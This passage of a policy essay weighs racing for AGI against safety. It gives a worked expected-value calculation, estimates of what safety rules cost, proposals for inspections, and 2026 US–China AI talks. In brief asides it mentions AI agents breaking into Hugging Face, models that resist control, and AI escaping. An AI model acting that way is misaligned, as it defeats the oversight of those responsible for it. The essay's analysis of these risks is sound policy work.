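Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in a race can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting safety rules or overthrow its government. The plan also requires a president who wants to use the lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November may be a sign that this is changing.

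Treating AI as a matter of national security has also had benefits. In their proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, Anthropic and OpenAI appealed to competition with China, but they also asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models quickly and to share classified intelligence about threats. CAISI, whose work is part of a plan called "Winning the Race", has produced some of the best evidence of weak safeguards in Chinese models. A government that sees AI models as strategic assets is more likely to protect them from theft. It could do all of this without trying to build AGI before its rivals.

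Rivals who fear each other can sometimes agree to be more careful. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, though they still regarded each other as enemies and kept building missiles. They took these limited steps only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded them that they needed to.

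## How much worse would a Chinese lead have to be to justify racing?

People can want the United States to build AGI first and still think racing is a mistake. Racing improves America's chance of coming first, but if its critics are right, it also raises the chance that nobody will control the AGI. Whether racing is justified therefore depends on how a Chinese AGI compares with both an American one and an uncontrolled one.

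### A break-even calculation

This example uses invented numbers. A future in which Americans build AGI first and keep control of it has a value of 1, and a future in which the builder loses control, whoever that is, has a value of 0. A future in which China builds it first and keeps control has a value of *v*. Readers can find their own *v* by imagining a gamble. Someone whose *v* is 0.6 would be equally happy with a controlled Chinese AGI for certain or a 60% chance of a controlled American one and a 40% chance of loss of control.

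Suppose that without a race, whoever builds AGI first has a 0.8 chance of keeping control of it, and the United States has a 0.7 chance of being first. The expected value is 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*). If racing lowers the chance of control to 0.7 and raises the American chance to 0.9, the expected value becomes 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1*v*). Racing is then better only if *v* is below about 0.41.

At a *v* of 0.6, the expected value is 0.704 without racing and 0.672 with it. At a *v* of 0.2, it is 0.608 without racing and 0.644 with it. People with either *v* clearly prefer an American AGI, but only those with a *v* of 0.2 have a reason to race. Someone who doesn't care which country wins has a *v* of 1, and racing lowers their expected value from 0.8 to 0.7 with no offsetting benefit.

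The break-even point changes a lot if racing is slightly more or less dangerous than in the example. In the table, only the chance of keeping control in a race varies.

| Chance of control in a race | Racing is better if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | −0.11 |

A change of five percentage points in the chance of controlling an AGI is enough to reverse the answer for many people, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. In the last row, racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a controlled Chinese AGI would be worse than losing control. A few people may think so, for instance because they fear a permanent totalitarian state more than extinction.

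The example also assumes that Chinese and American developers are equally likely to keep control. If Chinese developers were ten percentage points less likely to do so, with or without a race, the break-even *v* would rise from 0.41 to about 0.47. Carelessness in Chinese labs would therefore strengthen the case for racing only slightly.

### What a few months are worth

Unlike the choice in the example so far, real decisions seldom settle which country ends up with AGI. When Washington speeds up a data centre permit or drops a testing requirement, it changes how many months China will be behind. One person who replied to Tomás B. made this point by describing the choice as one between a longer and a shorter American lead.

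To allow for this, suppose that coming first might not be decisive, in which case both countries end up with AGI and the outcome is worth halfway between 1 and *v*. The person with a *v* of 0.2, who had a reason to race before, now has a reason only if the chance that first place is decisive is above 62.5%. Even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control has a reason to race only if that chance is above about 42%. Lasting dominance looks hard to win, so many people who strongly prefer an American AGI should still hesitate to race for it.

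A supporter of racing can fairly reply that small steps add little danger, just as they add little lead. Each step's benefit then has to be compared with its own danger. Suppose we start from the no-race numbers and again treat first place as decisive. If a step makes America one percentage point more likely to come first, a person with a *v* of 0.2 should accept it if it lowers the chance of keeping control by less than about 0.8 percentage points. For a person with a *v* of 0.6, the limit is about 0.4 points.

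Some steps, such as protecting American models from theft, easily meet this standard because they lengthen the lead and take almost nothing away from safety work. Skipping a safety test to release a model a month earlier could easily fail to meet it, especially if the test was designed to detect signs that the model resists control.

### What safety rules cost

The same comparison applies in reverse to a safety rule, which may shorten the American lead but improve the chance of keeping AI under control. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written for Astral Codex Ten before GPT-6 came out, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to measure how much safety rules would shorten the lead. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Broadly, all three would have the largest developers test whether their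 models could help someone cause mass casualties.

Alexander first estimates the cost of the tests. METR and Apollo Research already run similar ones, and he guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, respectively. He budgets $25 million for a company to run the tests itself. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that staff, delay and complexity would bring the real figure closer to 1%. He thinks the next round of demands, for outside audits and ways to check where chips are, might add another 1%.

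He estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If rules make training 2% more expensive, the United States can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. He estimates that the tenfold advantage gives the United States a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to that lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

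Alexander also considers that he may be badly wrong. If ten rules each added 10% to the cost of training, that cost would double and the advantage would fall to five times. On the same assumption about doublings, the lead would shrink by roughly four to seven months, which could matter in a close race. But he sees nothing of that size among the current proposals.

His estimate is informal, and it partly reflects how little these laws require. Testing causes little delay when a company may release the model whatever the result. A rule that made a company stop until it had fixed a problem would cause more delay, but it would also do more for safety. A two-week halt would use up 6–8% of a lead of six to eight months. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs learn from American releases and would have to wait for them too.

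Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft. Alexander points out that precautions against an AI escaping also make it harder for Chinese spies to get in. Tracking where chips go would expose smugglers, and could later help enforce a pause. Alexander also argues that a modest rule now could keep a panicked government from imposing a much harsher one after an accident.

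Alexander is more worried about rules on ordinary uses of AI. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required businesses, schools and hospitals that use AI for important decisions to check every year whether it discriminates. The law has little effect on the companies that train the largest models, but it could discourage thousands of small organisations from using them, and China is strongest at putting AI to use. He also finds it odd that some people who call safety rules a gift to China support selling it Nvidia's chips. Those sales could cut the American computing advantage to about two to one, according to the Institute for Progress's figures.

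### Widening the lead in order to slow down

Amodei wants the United States to have a longer lead and to use part of it for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and curbs on copying, to give the democracies room to slow down.

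If the plan worked, it would avoid the trade-off in the break-even calculation. Suppose it raised the chance of control to 0.85 and America's chance of coming first to 0.8. The expected value would be 0.782 at a *v* of 0.6 and 0.714 at a *v* of 0.2. Both people would prefer the plan to either of their original choices.

Slowing down uses up a country's lead. A country that is eight months ahead and stops for five has three months left. If its leaders think a three-month lead is dangerously small, they will keep going until they are further ahead, and may never feel far enough ahead to stop. Qian found in Washington that nobody could say how large a lead would be enough.

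Beijing objects that China would fall behind first and would then have no way to make the United States slow down. Even a Chinese official who thought Amodei was sincere would have little reason to rely on the next American president.

This suspicion predates Amodei's essay. In July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They expected the Americans to tighten their controls anyway, as Amodei later requested, and thought this would push Chinese companies to build what they could no longer buy.

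China would gain something from the plan because it would give the leading country room to be careful, and an AGI that escaped in California could harm people in Shanghai too. But China could get the same protection, and keep its chips, if both countries accepted limits at the same time.

### What inspectors could check

Most people who want to stop AI development are asking for this kind of limit. Alexander quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China would also sign, enforced well enough for each country to be sure the others had stopped.

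Inspectors could probably verify limits on large training runs, at least for a while. These runs need tens of thousands of advanced chips, in buildings that satellites can see and that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips or track new ones with tags, and compare a developer's records with its electricity use. Each country could also test the models the other released.

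Research would be hard to verify. A better training method is a few pages of mathematics that a scientist can memorize, and it may let a developer get the same results with far fewer chips. From outside a data centre, it is hard to tell whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, and both governments would be reluctant to show that to the other's engineers. Beijing has already objected to tracking devices, summoning Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its chips contained them.

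Arms control has worked better where inspectors could count the weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then ran a secret bioweapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. AI development falls between these two cases, because inspectors could easily find data centres but not research that a country wanted to hide.

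How good the inspections must be depends on *v*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement both countries kept would raise the chance of control to 0.9 and leave America's chance of coming first at 0.7. If China cheated without being caught, those chances would fall to 0.7 and 0.4. A person with a *v* of 0.2 should prefer the agreement to a race only if the chance of undetected cheating is below 12.5%. A person with a *v* of 0.6, whose best alternative to the agreement is not racing, could accept up to about 34%. Good inspections therefore matter most to the people who most fear a Chinese AGI, who also have the best excuse for rejecting an agreement without them.

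Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence by sabotage, which would not require a treaty. But a government would still have to find out how close its rival was to superintelligence without the rival's help. If it overestimated the rival's progress, it might attack a harmless project and start a war, and if it underestimated that progress, it would act too late. Deterrence would work better with some of the inspections a treaty would use, so the two proposals are less opposed than they look.

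### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but not about inspections. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that during Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the U.S. side. In June he told a New York audience that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, he added that China was willing to talk because the United States was in the lead, so the United States had to stay ahead.

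Bessent may be right that an American lead helps bring about talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident that the United States is ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But by Bessent's reasoning, the United States could never trade its lead for anything, because giving it up would end the talks.

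The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade with America. Before Xi came to Washington later that month, American officials announced plans for a line on which the two governments could warn each other about AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

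Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that both governments announced the incident line and a further round of talks by November, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the talks an AI dialogue. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

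A hotline for AI incidents could prevent a war that neither government wants. If AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not an attack. But a president using the hotline might not yet know whose agents were responsible, and the other president might not believe him. The governments also haven't said what counts as an incident or who will answer the calls.

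Bessent promised a little more on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This could make both countries' AI safer without either having to slow down. It would also require little trust between them, because a good test works no matter who invented it. Each country might still keep its best tests secret if sharing them would reveal what its own models could do.

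Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's version was vaguer. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

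In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more, at least as Bessent describes it, but it would be very hard to verify. It isn't clear whether an officer would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer who approves whatever the machine recommends would leave much the same records as one who thinks about each recommendation, and an army could change its software on the first day of a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

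A government could keep all these promises and still build AGI as fast as it can. Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to preserve their advantage, and Washington was still tightening its chip controls. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that people had to be careful with it. His "joint guardrails" do not seem to limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

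Some Americans outside the administration were growing more worried. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, had taken out the newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI war". On 22 November he published an essay warning that people might not be able to control a superintelligence and urging researchers to leave what he called the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

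The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. By early December no account of it had been widely reported, so it may have taken place quietly or been postponed.

On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). But he insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year. The two countries' armed forces had held two rounds of talks in November on avoiding crises and unsafe encounters, but a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Inspecting each other's data centres would require far more of both governments.
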